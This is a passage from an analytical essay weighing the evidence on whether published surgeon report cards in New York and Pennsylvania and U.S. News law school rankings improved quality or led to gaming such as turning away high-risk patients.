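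O. Wayne Isom, who chaired heart surgery at a large New York City hospital, was less gloomy when he spoke to Robeznieks. He suggested that a patient whose doctor is distracted by the thought of a scorecard may be better off with a different one, and that doctors who are uncomfortable with high-risk cases should refer them to colleagues who are comfortable with them. Dranove and colleagues thought a report card might match sick patients with confident doctors in this way. It works if a better doctor is nearby, willing and available. A bypass patient can often wait for one, but a patient in cardiogenic shock may have only hours.

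### Grades that referring doctors hardly used

Most cardiologists surveyed in New York said that surgeons' report cards had little influence on where they sent patients. Surgeons would have an obvious reason to protect their rates if a higher rate lost them referrals. Brown, Epstein and Schneider (2013), in *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists*, surveyed the cardiologists in 2011, after twenty years of report cards. According to Newswise's *Study shows cardiac surgeon report cards do not influence referrals* (2013), 317 responded, and 94 percent of them knew about the report cards. Only 25 percent said the report cards had a moderate or substantial influence on their referrals, and 71 percent had not discussed them with any patient. A survey in 1996 had also found little effect on referrals.

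The title of the press release overstates this, since a quarter of the state's cardiologists can send surgeons many patients. Doctors may also underestimate how much a published table influences them, because they like to think they rely on their own judgment of colleagues. Still, a later survey of heart surgery patients in Pennsylvania had a similar result. Schneider and Epstein concluded that publication had "virtually no direct impact" on the patients' choice of hospital or surgeon, as quoted in Relias Media's *How many patients really use quality report cards?*

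Surgeons may have turned patients away to protect a number that hardly anyone used partly out of embarrassment and fear for their careers, which fit the surveys better than competition for patients does. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) analyzed the state's reports fifteen years after the program began and found that good or bad results made no difference to a hospital's or surgeon's later share of patients. But the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report came out. Some of them may have been near the end of their careers anyway, with results that were slipping for that reason. Still, the report card would have looked dangerous to surgeons who saw colleagues leave, whether or not patients read it.

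### Why doctors might exaggerate

The doctors who answered these surveys were not neutral. In the survey by Narins and colleagues, 85 percent disagreed that death rates accurately measure a doctor's quality, and 85 percent thought the risk adjustment too weak to protect doctors who take on high-risk cases. A doctor who wants the state to stop publishing the figures can argue that they are unfair to doctors, which will persuade few people, or that they lead to patients' deaths. A trustee of the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organization in the country, made the second argument when he warned Robeznieks that report cards could give physicians incentives to avoid sicker patients. Doctors filling in a questionnaire would have known that saying report cards harmed patients would help their side.

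Anonymity let doctors confess safely, but it also let them exaggerate. A doctor who disliked public report cards could tick "strongly agree" without consequence, and nobody checked the answers against a list of patients. A surgeon may also refuse a frail patient for several reasons at once, because the operation looks unwise, the family is hesitant and the surgeon's published rate is already poor that year. The surgeon may later remember only the last reason, since it puts the blame on the state government.

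Doctors also had a reason to understate. Refusing a patient who needs an operation to protect one's own reputation is deeply shameful for a surgeon to admit, yet 62 percent of the New York surgeons admitted to something very like it. So many are unlikely to have invented it. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the motive was common, but poor evidence of how often it decided a case, and they contain nothing about what happened to the patients. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports that researchers at Duke University found no decline in access to bypass surgery in New York after reporting began. That could be true even if every surgeon answered honestly, provided that the refused patients found another surgeon.

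Some of the hostility is to naming individuals rather than to publishing results at all. In *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*, 55 percent of the trainees opposed publishing death rates for individual surgeons, while 89 percent favored publishing them for hospitals. Only 44 trainees (17 percent) responded, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference in support is large.

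### Inside the law schools

Espeland and Sauder used long interviews instead of questionnaires. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) draws on 140 interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with people from 70 of the roughly 200 accredited law schools, including 37 current or former deans. The researchers promised to keep names and schools confidential. Half of the interviews took place at seven schools chosen for their differences in rank, region and purpose, where the researchers could compare the accounts of people in different jobs. Elsewhere they chose mostly deans, aiming for variety, and asked each interviewee to suggest others with unusual or insightful opinions. They sought out people who favored the rankings, but fewer than 5 percent of the administrators they interviewed did. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) builds on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other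 administrators, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *New RSF Book Engines of Anxiety in the News*.

The deans described pressure from their universities over rankings. One met with the university's president about something else, and the president demanded a plan for getting the law school into the second of the four tiers U.S. News used. The dean offered to start on it the following year, but the president wanted it in six months because, the dean said, the trustees were "chewing on him." Another new president told all the university's deans that he would judge them partly on rankings. Every dean hired in the previous three years said that the school's rank had been an important issue, openly or implicitly, in the job interview.

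The pressure then passed down to the staff. People in admissions and career offices compared themselves to sports coaches, who lose their jobs after a bad season. One school was forcing out its placement director over the employment figures. At another, a big new scholarship program for applicants with high LSAT scores effectively drove out the dean of admissions, who did not believe in admitting students on numbers alone. The school tied part of the next dean's pay to the entering class's numbers, and the median score rose by a point or two.

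A law school admissions officer told Sauder and Espeland about having to shift scholarship money from students who needed help to students whose scores would raise the school's median. When the researchers asked four admissions deans at a recruiting fair about this, all four immediately agreed that merit scholarships had all but replaced need-based ones. Applicants with high scores learned to use offers from higher-ranked schools to get more money from lower-ranked ones. One dean suspected that an applicant was immature and lazy but admitted the student anyway, because an LSAT score of 162, high for that school, was too good to pass up.

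U.S. News asked what share of graduates had jobs, and it counted most of those who could not be found as unemployed. In 1998 the University of Texas fell from 18th to 29th because 61 recent graduates had not returned a survey. Career offices therefore worked hard to find graduates. One director and her staff of four spent most of six weeks each year tracking down those who had not replied, and considered hiring private detectives. Another director, the only career counselor for more than 600 students, spent about a day a week on the statistics and could not see students that day. Because any job counted, career offices were also under pressure to steer people toward whatever work was available. One interviewee described asking graduates whether they could paint nails in a beauty salon until the figures were in.

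Deans complained most bitterly about the glossy magazines that law schools mailed to the people who rated reputations for U.S. News, especially just before the survey went out. One dean found that a school with a modest mailing list spent over $100,000 a year on its magazine, which also took up one employee's full time. Many recipients threw the magazines away unread. The deans knew this because they did the same with other schools' magazines, but they were afraid to stop sending their own. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this shift of effort from unmeasured to measured work, though here much of the effort probably did not even affect the ratings.

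Some of the testimony was more favorable. One dean said U.S. News had forced law schools to do a better job of placing students, and even some critics agreed that schools should always have been asking where their graduates went and how many passed the bar. Some of the hours that career offices spent chasing graduates were needed to collect this information.

### Confessions and accusations

Interviewees mostly described gaming at other schools, and few said that their own school did it. One complained that two named competitors had created probation programs so that the scores of weak entrants would not count, and that schools that played fair suffered for it. Sauder and Espeland suspected that some stories were exaggerated or untrue, and reported a practice only if it was publicly documented, if interviewees described it at their own schools, or if several specific examples supported it.

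Confessions of gaming deserve the most weight, because nobody had much to gain by inventing them. A professor who had chaired admissions at a top-50 law school said it had moved 30 students from its full-time to its part-time program, which raised the median LSAT score and improved the student-teacher ratio. Several administrators admitted that their schools pressed professors to take leave in the spring, because U.S. News counted the teachers present in the fall. The student-teacher ratio was worth only 3 percent of the score, so schools that rearranged leave to improve it probably also tried to raise their LSAT scores.

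On other points the deans had reasons to exaggerate. In 2005, 173 of the 181 deans of accredited schools had signed a public letter condemning the rankings, so most of those interviewed were defending a position they had already taken. A dean who cuts aid for poor students or eases out a colleague will also find it more comfortable to blame U.S. News than to call it a choice. And when deans compared the present with the years before rankings, they relied on memory, and people tend to remember the past as better than it was.

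The interviews also cannot show how common any practice was. Sauder and Espeland did not draw a random sample, so counts of their interviewees would reveal little about law schools in general, and they rightly write "many" and "several" instead of giving percentages. The harm to students is also unmeasured. Students plausibly lost something when their only counselor spent a day a week on statistics, but nobody compared their careers with those of students elsewhere. Changes in who got into law school do show up in admissions data, which are better evidence than recollection.

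The deans' fears had a firmer basis than the surgeons' in one respect, because applicants did read the rankings. Sauder and Espeland found in several years of application figures that each step up within the top 50 brought a school an average of about 19 more applications and slightly raised the share of admitted students who enrolled.

### Reactivity and discipline

Espeland and Sauder use the word "reactivity" to mean that people change their behavior because someone is measuring them, which alters what the measurement was supposed to record. Reactivity includes gaming, honest improvement, and changes that are neither, such as a new idea of what a good law school is.

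Rankings can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a school drops several places because of a trivial difference in the figures. Some strong applicants see the new rank and apply elsewhere, the next class arrives with lower scores, and the school drops again, this time with some justification. Sauder and Espeland found signs of this loop in their application data. A school's rank affected where top applicants applied, and where they applied strongly predicted the school's later rank. A ranking that began as a poor description of the schools could become more accurate in this way.

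Rankings also change schools' behavior by putting unlike schools on a single scale. Before the rankings, law deans held that every accredited school was a good school, and that schools could differ in whom they served. On a single scale, half of them must fall below the median, and a school that trains poor students for public service looks like a worse version of Harvard. One dean resisted this by telling each entering class to be proud of being in the bottom quarter, since the school got there by taking chances on students and sending them into low-paid public work. That dean had the support of superiors, but deans of similar schools said they felt pushed to abandon their mission.

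Their second idea, that rankings act as a form of discipline, comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He wrote about a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, so they learn to watch themselves. Organizations often comply with outside demands on paper and carry on as before, but Espeland and Sauder argue that law schools could not do this with rankings because the people inside them came to care. An admissions director at an elite school said she put a lot of pressure on herself about the ranking, even though her dean put none on her. Students who failed to get into a first-tier school came to think of themselves as second-tier people. Deans with only a few years in the job were less angry about the rankings than older ones and treated them as a fact of life, perhaps because universities had begun to choose deans who had plans for raising their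 school's rank.

The idea of discipline explains behavior that rewards alone do not, such as why schools kept mailing magazines they believed nobody read. It is harder to test than the claim that schools respond to incentives, because almost any response to a ranking, including resentment, can count as a sign of discipline. Its most useful prediction is that the effects will last. If a publisher changes its formula, a school that has hired staff for their skill with numbers and come to judge itself by its rank should change more slowly than one that was only trying to raise its score.

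### Business and dental schools

Sauder and Espeland also interviewed 30 administrators at 25 business schools to see how much depended on U.S. News being the only influential ranking of law schools. Several influential publications rank business schools, and their formulas differ. *Business Week*, for example, relied heavily on surveys of students and recruiters, while the *Financial Times* gave most weight to graduates' salaries. The business schools also moved money around and gamed the rankings, but their administrators worried less about small drops and felt more in control of their schools' reputations. Most thought the rankings had done both good and harm.

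Having several rankings is a reasonable explanation, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. Sauder and Espeland acknowledge that business school deans may be more at ease with market measures. The range of schools ranked may matter as much. The magazines ranked only the top 25 or 50 business schools, so the business schools in the sample were elite. U.S. News placed every accredited law school and publicly put some in a fourth, bottom tier. Business school rankings had no such tier, so their deans never had to explain a fall into it.

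Dental schools avoided being ranked by agreeing among themselves to withhold the information that U.S. News asked for. Some law schools refused on their own in the early years, but the magazine estimated the missing figures itself, almost always too low, so a school that refused could expect a worse rank than one that cooperated. Law deans therefore kept sending in their figures, even though they signed a joint letter against the rankings every year. In *Engines of Anxiety*, Espeland and Sauder suggest that law schools might refuse together, as the dental schools did. But they interviewed only four people in dental education, too few to show whether dental students were better or worse off without a ranking.

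## What the records of operated patients show

New York's registry has recorded every bypass operation in the state since 1989, and it shows that patients died less often once the grading began. Hannan and colleagues (1994) followed all 57,187 patients at the state's 30 heart surgery hospitals who had bypass surgery and no other heart operation at the same time, from 1989 through 1992. The share who died in the hospital fell from 3.52 to 2.78 percent, which is roughly 105 fewer deaths a year for about 14,300 annual operations. The risk-adjusted rate fell much further, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent, a drop of 41 percent. Hannan helped run the program, and he and his colleagues believed it had played a significant role in the decline. They recommended similar programs for other operations and illnesses.

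### Fewer deaths among sicker patients

The actual death rate fell by 21 percent, but the adjusted rate fell by 41 percent because hospitals reported that their patients were getting sicker. Under the state's formula, that gap means the predicted death rate must have risen by about 34 percent in three years. So only about half of the 41 percent drop came from a lower actual death rate, and the rest came from a rise in the risk that hospitals recorded, some of which may have been upcoding.

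Some of the rise in recorded risk was probably genuine. In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) also found that New York's bypass patients were at increasing risk before surgery. They used national records from Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over, and the state did not use those records for its grades.

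Hannan and colleagues tested their statistical model by sorting patients into ten levels of severity. At every level, the number of deaths was close to the number the model predicted. The model therefore doesn't systematically underestimate the chance of death for patients with a high recorded risk, which is reassuring for surgeons who take many of them. But the test can't detect frailty that isn't on the form. A good match over four years of data also wouldn't show whether hospitals recorded a condition more freely in 1992 than in 1989.

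The study counted only deaths in the hospital, so it could miss deaths that happen after discharge if hospitals start sending patients home sooner. Baker and colleagues found this problem in Cleveland, where hospitals published death rates for six medical conditions, including heart attack, pneumonia and stroke. Fewer patients died in the hospital, but more died soon after discharge. The death rate within 30 days hardly changed for most of the conditions, and for stroke it rose by 4.3 percentage points. Peterson and colleagues counted all deaths within 30 days of surgery, wherever they happened, and still found a large fall in New York.

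### The fall in other states

Heart surgery was getting safer across the country in these years, so a fall in New York's death rate proves little by itself about report cards. Peterson and colleagues compared the state's Medicare patients with those in the rest of the country. Between 1987 and 1992 the 30-day death rate, before risk adjustment, fell by 33 percent in New York and 19 percent nationwide. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery of any state.

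This is the best evidence from the early years that the program saved lives, but it also reduces the improvement that can be credited to the program. If New York had only kept pace with the country, its death rate would still have fallen by 19 percent, which is more than half of the improvement. The actual rate ended up about 17 percent lower than it would have been under the national trend.

The timing of the trend fits poorly with publication as the cause. According to California Healthline, the researchers called the trend "profound" partly because it came immediately after the program began. Hospitals started reporting to the registry in 1989, but the public saw no figures until December 1990. Any improvement before then was a response to the state's counting of deaths or to something else.

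Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (1997), studied Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of results. Its death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.7 percent in 1990 to 3.5 percent in 1992 and 3.3 percent in 1994. After risk adjustment, the fall was 35 percent over the first two years and 42 percent over all four, about as large as the fall in New York, which had report cards.

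Ghali and colleagues also looked at Medicare death rates and judged the trends in New York, Massachusetts, northern New England and the country as a whole to be generally similar. Peterson and colleagues, using data from the same national program, found New York clearly ahead. Ghali and colleagues were asking a slightly different question, whether a large fall could happen without public reporting, and Massachusetts was enough to show that it could. But Massachusetts is a poor guide to how much New York would have improved without its program, because it had only 12 hospitals doing these operations and its death rate had further to fall. Its rate in 1992 was about what New York's had been in 1989.

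Massachusetts also provides a check on recorded risk. The predicted death rate there, calculated the same way, rose by about 15 percent between 1990 and 1992. No hospital in the state had a published grade, so something else must have made patients sicker or led hospitals to record more of their illnesses. The report cards could explain part of New York's steeper rise of 34 percent over three years. But the Massachusetts figures come from administrative data, while New York's come from a registry that was new in 1989, when hospital staff may still have been learning to fill in the form.

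Later Medicare data favor the report cards, but less strongly than they first appear to. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues, 2003) compared five regions with the rest of the country from 1994 to 1999. Each region had public reporting, a formal improvement program or both. After risk adjustment, the odds of dying were 34 percent lower in New York and 21 percent lower in Pennsylvania. Those gaps hardly changed over the six years, however, so they may have causes that predate the report cards. One possible cause in New York is that the state concentrated its bypass surgery in 30 hospitals, which averaged about 480 operations a year each. Chassin and colleagues mention earlier research in the state showing that surgeons who operate more often lose fewer patients. New Jersey provides stronger evidence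 for the report cards, because it was the only one of the five regions to start its program during the study and the only one where the adjusted death rate fell significantly faster than elsewhere.

The public may not need to see the figures for care to improve. Hospitals in northern New England improved by sending teams to visit one another and working out which practices gave the best results. The review *Cardiac surgery report cards* describes this approach as highly effective there and in Veterans Affairs Administration hospitals, and recommends it as a way to improve care without encouraging surgeons to avoid risky patients. Ghali and colleagues' comparison gives this view some support, because deaths fell by similar amounts in northern New England and New York.

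### Emergency patients in Albany

An example of what one hospital did differently makes the case for report cards easier to believe. In 1994, Dziuban and colleagues described St. Peter's Hospital in Albany, whose adjusted death rate in 1991 was significantly above the state average. The state health department worked with the hospital to find out why, and the problem was in the care of patients who needed emergency bypass surgery. According to *Managed competition* (1997), a report in the medical trade press, the hospital found that its doctors were not spending enough time stabilizing these patients before operating. Compared with other hospitals, they also made less use of the intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that inflates and deflates inside the aorta to help a failing heart.

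The hospital changed its procedures. In 1992, 11 of its 42 emergency bypass patients had died. In 1993, all 54 survived.

Luck can't explain a change that large. If the death rate had stayed at 26 percent, the chance of 54 survivors in a row would be less than one in ten million, and even at 13 percent it would be about one in 2,000. The hospital also doesn't seem to have improved its figures by turning emergencies away, because it took more of them. Chassin, who had been the state's health commissioner, argued that publishing the data would not have brought about the change if nobody had helped the hospital analyze its care.

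Even here, the number of lives the hospital saved is somewhat uncertain. A patient who dies before surgery, while doctors are trying to stabilize him, never enters the registry. A patient who recovers well enough to wait a few days may no longer count as an emergency. Both would make the results for emergency surgery look better. The change was very probably still good, since rushing an unstable patient into surgery is dangerous, but a full account would need to follow everyone who arrived at St. Peter's needing an emergency bypass.

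### Surgeons who stopped operating

New York's average could also have improved because 27 surgeons who did few bypass operations stopped doing them between 1989 and 1992. In some cases, hospitals had restricted these surgeons because of the state's results. *Managed competition* gives their adjusted death rates as 2.5 to 5 times the state average, so patients were better off with other surgeons.

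But these departures explain only a little of the statewide fall. *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality* (Hannan, Kumar and colleagues, 1995) reports that the share of patients whose surgeon did 50 or fewer operations a year dropped from 7.6 to 5.7 percent. If those surgeons' patients had died at three times the state average rate, moving 1.9 percent of the state's patients from them to average surgeons would have lowered the state's adjusted death rate by about 0.16 of a percentage point. The rate actually fell by 1.72 points.

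The adjusted death rate fell by 60 percent among the surgeons who operated least. Hannan and colleagues found that this was partly because surgeons with high death rates left and much better ones arrived, and that surgeons who kept doing few operations had not improved enough to explain the drop. But the rate also fell by 34 percent among surgeons who did more than 150 operations a year. Most of New York's improvement must have come from busy surgeons, either because they and their hospitals gave better care or because their patients were at lower risk than the state's model estimated.

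Surgeons continued to leave in later years. Jha and Epstein's *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* found that surgeons with the worst rates were much more likely than others to quit. The study covered 31 hospitals from 1989 to 2002, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*. Some of those surgeons may only have been unlucky. At the state's 1992 death rate, a surgeon with 200 average patients would average between five and six deaths, but about one in nine surgeons of average skill would have nine or more by chance, a rate at least 60 percent above the state's. If unlucky surgeons stop operating, the published figures will tend to improve without any benefit to patients.

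### What a good grade predicted

The grades still reflected more than luck. Jha and Epstein found that the results in one report predicted how patients fared afterward, which matters because the figures are already old when patients see them. According to MDedge's summary of the study, *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*, patients of the better-rated surgeons and hospitals had a 50 percent lower risk of dying than patients of the worse-rated ones. Jha took this as a sign that the reporting system was good.

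A grade that predicts the next grade must be measuring something that lasts, but not necessarily skill. A surgeon who turned away frail patients one year will probably do so the next, and a hospital that records every possible risk factor will keep doing so. Gaming ability, in Frankel and Kartik's sense, can be as stable as quality. But patient selection and the recording of risk factors would have to vary enormously between surgeons to produce a twofold difference in deaths without any difference in skill.

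Patients could therefore have gained a great deal by using the reports, but Jha and Epstein found no change in market share to suggest that they did. Mukamel and Mushlin, however, had found in 1998 that surgeons with better published results gained market share after the reports came out. Their analysis left out other reasons for choosing a surgeon, such as distance, which may explain some of those gains. Jha and Epstein, in turn, may have missed a small shift because the data are so noisy. The reports probably led some patients to choose different surgeons, but too few to threaten most surgeons' income.

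### Losing patients or losing face

If few patients moved, surgeons must have had other reasons to care about their grades. The economist Jonathan Kolstad (2013) tried to measure those reasons, using Pennsylvania's report cards. In standard economic theory, information about quality changes what a seller does only if it changes what buyers do. Kolstad allowed for a second motive, the wish to perform well for its own sake, and looked for a way to tell the two apart:

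1. He estimated from patients' records how they and their doctors chose surgeons, and how much the report cards changed those choices.
2. From this he calculated how much each surgeon stood to gain or lose in business because of the report cards.
3. He measured how much the report card told each surgeon that was new. Surgeons already knew how many of their own patients had died, but they had little idea how their results compared with those of other surgeons once everyone's figures were adjusted for risk.
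4. He then compared the changes in surgeons' performance with both the business at stake and the news they had received.

The method works because the two motives don't always coincide. A surgeon in a remote town might learn that her adjusted death rate is twice the average, yet have little business to lose because few of her patients can easily go elsewhere. A surgeon in Philadelphia might have a dozen rivals nearby but learn only that his results are about what he expected. If the first surgeon improves more than the second, competition for patients is unlikely to be the reason.

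Kolstad found that surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the news about their own performance as to the financial incentive. This agrees with the weak evidence on market share and helps explain why surgeons took the report cards so seriously even though most cardiologists ignored them.

Kolstad's label for the larger response, "intrinsic," may be too generous. It covers everything except the effect on patient demand, so it could include fear of a hospital board or of colleagues' contempt as well as professional pride. Pennsylvania's surgeons learned how they compared at the same time as everyone else, so nobody can tell from their behavior whether a confidential letter would have worked as well. This matters a great deal for policy, because surgeons have less reason to refuse frail patients if the results are private. The study also depends on adjusted death rates, which a surgeon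 upset by a bad result can lower by choosing safer patients as well as by operating better.

### New Yorkers in Cleveland

Patients whom New York surgeons refuse can seek surgery in another state. To look for such patients, Omoigui and colleagues (1996) reviewed 9,442 bypass operations performed from 1989 through 1993 at the Cleveland Clinic, a large Ohio hospital that draws heart patients from far away. Of these operations, 482 were on patients from New York, who were unusually ill. Forty-four percent of them had already had open heart surgery, which makes a second operation more dangerous, compared with 37.4 percent of patients from other states outside Ohio and 21.5 percent of Ohioans. The New Yorkers' death rate was 5.2 percent, against 3.1 percent for patients from the other states and 2.9 percent for Ohioans. From 1980 to 1988, before the report cards, death rates among American patients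 had not differed in this way.

Omoigui and colleagues suggested that public reporting may have led New York doctors to send more high-risk patients to Cleveland. The fairer comparison is with patients from other states, because people everywhere are more likely to travel for a hard operation than for a routine one. The New York group had about ten more deaths over five years than it would have had at the death rate of patients from other states. That is a small number to base a conclusion on, and a change in the referral habits of a few cardiologists could have produced the difference.

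Peterson and colleagues found that older New Yorkers did not become more likely to leave the state for bypass surgery. Among patients aged 65 and over who had the operation, the share who had it outside New York fell from 12.5 percent in 1987 to 11.3 percent in 1992. Elderly heart attack patients also became more likely to have bypass surgery within the state after the program began. These data cover older residents of the whole state and every hospital they used, so they are much broader than the Cleveland records.

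The two findings can both be true, because Peterson and colleagues counted how many patients left and Omoigui and colleagues looked at how ill they were. Suppose 1,000 patients leave the state in one year, 50 of them gravely ill, and a few years later 900 leave, 150 of them gravely ill. The total has fallen, but the number of gravely ill patients leaving has tripled. The Medicare figures also end in 1992, so they cover only about one year in which individual surgeons had public grades. The rise in surgery after heart attacks is an average over all elderly patients, which could hide a fall among the frailest.

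The New York patients who had surgery in Cleveland were too few to explain New York's improvement, whatever their reason for going. There were about 96 of them a year, while New York's surgeons did about 14,300 bypass operations. If those surgeons had operated on all of them in 1992 and a fifth had died, nearly four times the death rate in Cleveland, the state's actual death rate would have been about 0.12 of a percentage point higher. That rate fell by 0.74 of a point between 1989 and 1992.

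### Patients missing from the records

Some of the patients whom surgeons refused had angioplasty, drugs or no treatment instead of going to Cleveland or elsewhere for surgery, so they appear in no record of bypass operations. If surgeons in 1992 turned away one in 23 of the patients they would have accepted in 1989, and a fifth of those turned away would have died after the operation, the refusals alone would have been enough to lower the actual death rate from 3.52 to 2.78 percent. Those refusals would come to about 600 patients a year, or four for each of the 150 surgeons in Burack's survey. Most of the surgeons who answered the survey admitted refusing at least one patient.

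Refusals almost certainly did not produce the whole fall in deaths. Deaths also declined in states that did not publish grades for surgeons. New York's surgeons were also operating more often, and the number of bypass operations grew by 12.6 percent in the three years before the state's report on 1994, according to Relias Media's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG*. The recorded risk of the patients rose as well, so unless upcoding hid the change, surgeons cannot have been turning away large numbers of people who looked dangerous on the state's form. But the report cards only need to explain why deaths fell more in New York than in the rest of the country, and a smaller number of refusals would be enough to produce that difference. If the Medicare percentages held for patients of all ages, refusing one patient in 35 would be enough.

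Better surgery and easier patients therefore look the same in these records. To tell them apart, researchers have to count deaths among everyone who might have needed the operation, whether or not they had it. Dranove and colleagues did this with heart attack patients and reached a much less favorable conclusion about the same report cards.

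## What the records of all heart attack patients show

Medicare records a patient's heart attack, later hospital stays and death even if every surgeon refuses to operate. Dranove and colleagues used these records to follow about 1.77 million people aged 65 and over who entered a hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. They concluded that the report cards in New York and Pennsylvania raised costs and left sicker patients worse off, at least in the first few years.

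### Patients whom surgeons can't choose

Most bypass operations are elective, or planned in advance, so a report card can change who has one. But a heart attack is an emergency, and someone who survives the first minutes generally ends up in a hospital, almost always the first one they reach. Surgeons who are worried about their published death rates can't change which of these patients are admitted.

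Heart attack patients are also likely candidates for bypass surgery. In 1994, 16 percent of elderly heart attack patients had the operation within a year, and they made up about a quarter of all elderly bypass patients. The main results don't include the other three quarters, who had no recent heart attack, although surgeons may find these patients easier to refuse.

The method is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in New York and Pennsylvania after their report cards came out and subtracts the change over the same years in states without them. This removes anything that always set the two states apart, and anything that changed everywhere, such as a new drug. For a patient's chance of having bypass surgery, the equation is roughly

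**chance of surgery = state average + year average + effects of age, sex, race and rural residence + p × (report card in force)**

The last term equals p for New Yorkers from 1991 and Pennsylvanians from 1993, and zero for everyone else, so p is the estimated effect of the report cards. New York's first report named only hospitals, so Dranove and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1993 as the starting year in both states. They report many of their results for both versions.

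Medicare claims contain little about how ill a patient is. As a substitute, Dranove and colleagues used the cost of the patient's hospital care in the year before the heart attack or operation. A person who needed $9,000 of hospital care last year is usually in worse health than one who needed none. A heart surgery department also can't change this figure by reporting more illness on a form, as it can with New York's registry. But the measure is crude, because about 70 percent of the heart attack patients had no hospital spending in the previous year. In most of the results, "sicker" therefore means only that the patient had been in a hospital during that year, for any reason.

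### Healthier bypass patients

The simplest version of the comparison uses average hospital spending in the year before, adjusted for inflation:

| Patients | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass surgery, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
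| Bypass surgery, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

Heart attack patients became sicker at about the same pace everywhere. Bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards and stayed the same elsewhere. The full analysis uses all eight years, corrects for the type of hospital and adds a second measure of illness, days in the hospital. In that analysis, bypass patients' illness fell by 3.7 to 5.3 percent in the report card states relative to other states, with no such decline among heart attack patients.

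The study's strongest result is that illness fell only in the group that doctors could select. Case selection would produce this pattern, but better surgery would not.

A heart attack patient's chance of bypass surgery within a year rose, however, by 0.60 or 0.91 percentage points, depending on the starting date, from an average of 13.1 percent. All of the increase was among patients who had not been in a hospital the year before, and the rate for the others hardly changed.

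Dranove and colleagues also found signs of the matching that report cards are supposed to encourage. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike in their past spending, and the sicker ones went more often to teaching hospitals, where average past spending rose by about 15 percent relative to other hospitals. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while the past spending of those at other hospitals fell by almost a fifth. This is an improvement if teaching hospitals give better care, which the researchers assumed because they couldn't observe quality directly. The sorting is also a slight problem for their analysis, because patients who almost always stay at the first hospital they reach shouldn't be able to sort themselves much.

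Treatment also became slower. The share of heart attack patients who had angioplasty within a day of arriving fell by about 2 percentage points, from an average of roughly 7 percent. Early bypass surgery and early catheterization, the test that shows where the arteries are blocked, became less common too. Dranove and colleagues thought treatment slowed because choosing and redirecting patients took time.

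### Relapses and deaths

After the report cards, hospital spending on the average heart attack patient rose by about 4 percent, and the share of patients who returned to the hospital with heart failure within a year rose by half a percentage point. The death rate rose by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 33 percent, but chance could explain that increase.

The harm fell on sicker patients, while healthier patients did slightly better than before on heart failure. Dranove and colleagues report that among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4 percent, and readmissions for another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5 percent. Deaths among sicker patients rose significantly, by 0.82 points, only in the version of the analysis that treats both report cards as starting in 1993.

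Those increases were smaller than they look. The 2.3 and 0.5 points are changes in sicker patients' readmission rates relative to those of healthier patients. Sicker patients' own rates rose by about 2.1 and 0.4 points. They also started with higher rates, about 13 and 7 percent, than the base rates, which are 1994 averages for all patients. Heart failure readmissions among sicker patients therefore rose by about a sixth rather than a quarter. That would still be serious harm if the report cards caused it.

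Dranove and colleagues then applied the same method to bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done. In the table below, an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

| Effect within a year (percentage points) | Bypass patients only | All heart attack patients | Heart attack patients, against three neighboring states | Heart attack patients, allowing for a separate trend |
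|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −1.17* | +0.45 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Return with heart failure | +0.14 | +0.50* | +0.41* | +0.01 |
| Return with another heart attack | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.17 | −0.23* |
| Bypass surgery | | +0.60* | +0.42 | +0.27* |
| Angioplasty | | −1.69 | −0.93 | +0.10 |

The report cards appear to have saved more than one bypass patient in a hundred in the first column, but they show no benefit in the second, which uses the same states, years and method. The first result agrees well with the fall in New York's deaths that Peterson and colleagues found. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths after surgery to surgeons operating on healthier people, not to better care.

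The two columns don't quite prove this, because most of the bypass patients in the first are not in the second, and surgery could have become safer for people who had not had a heart attack. Safer surgery would also barely change the second column. If surgery had become 1.17 points safer for the 13 percent of heart attack patients who had it, deaths among all heart attack patients would have fallen by only 0.15 of a point. The margin of error around the estimate of +0.45 runs from about −0.2 to +1.1, which just includes a fall of that size.

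### How much of the harm is certain

Only New York and Pennsylvania had report cards, so the effects of anything else that happened there in the early 1990s could be mistaken for effects of the report cards. Dranove and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

They first compared the two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The increase in spending was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but the evidence of selection was stronger. Among sicker patients, the chance of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point and the chance of angioplasty by about two, while healthier patients had more bypass surgery. Readmissions for heart failure still rose among sicker patients, by about 1.5 percentage points.

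The second check, in the last column of the table, allowed for New York and Pennsylvania having followed a different trend from other states all along. With this change, the harm to the average patient nearly disappears, and the decline in angioplasty disappears too. Dranove and colleagues point out that such a trend is hard to tell apart from the effect of a report card that arrives late in the period, so the check may also remove some of a real effect. But angioplasty was spreading quickly in these years, and if doctors in New York and Pennsylvania were merely slower to adopt it, the main comparison would wrongly count that as an effect of the report cards.

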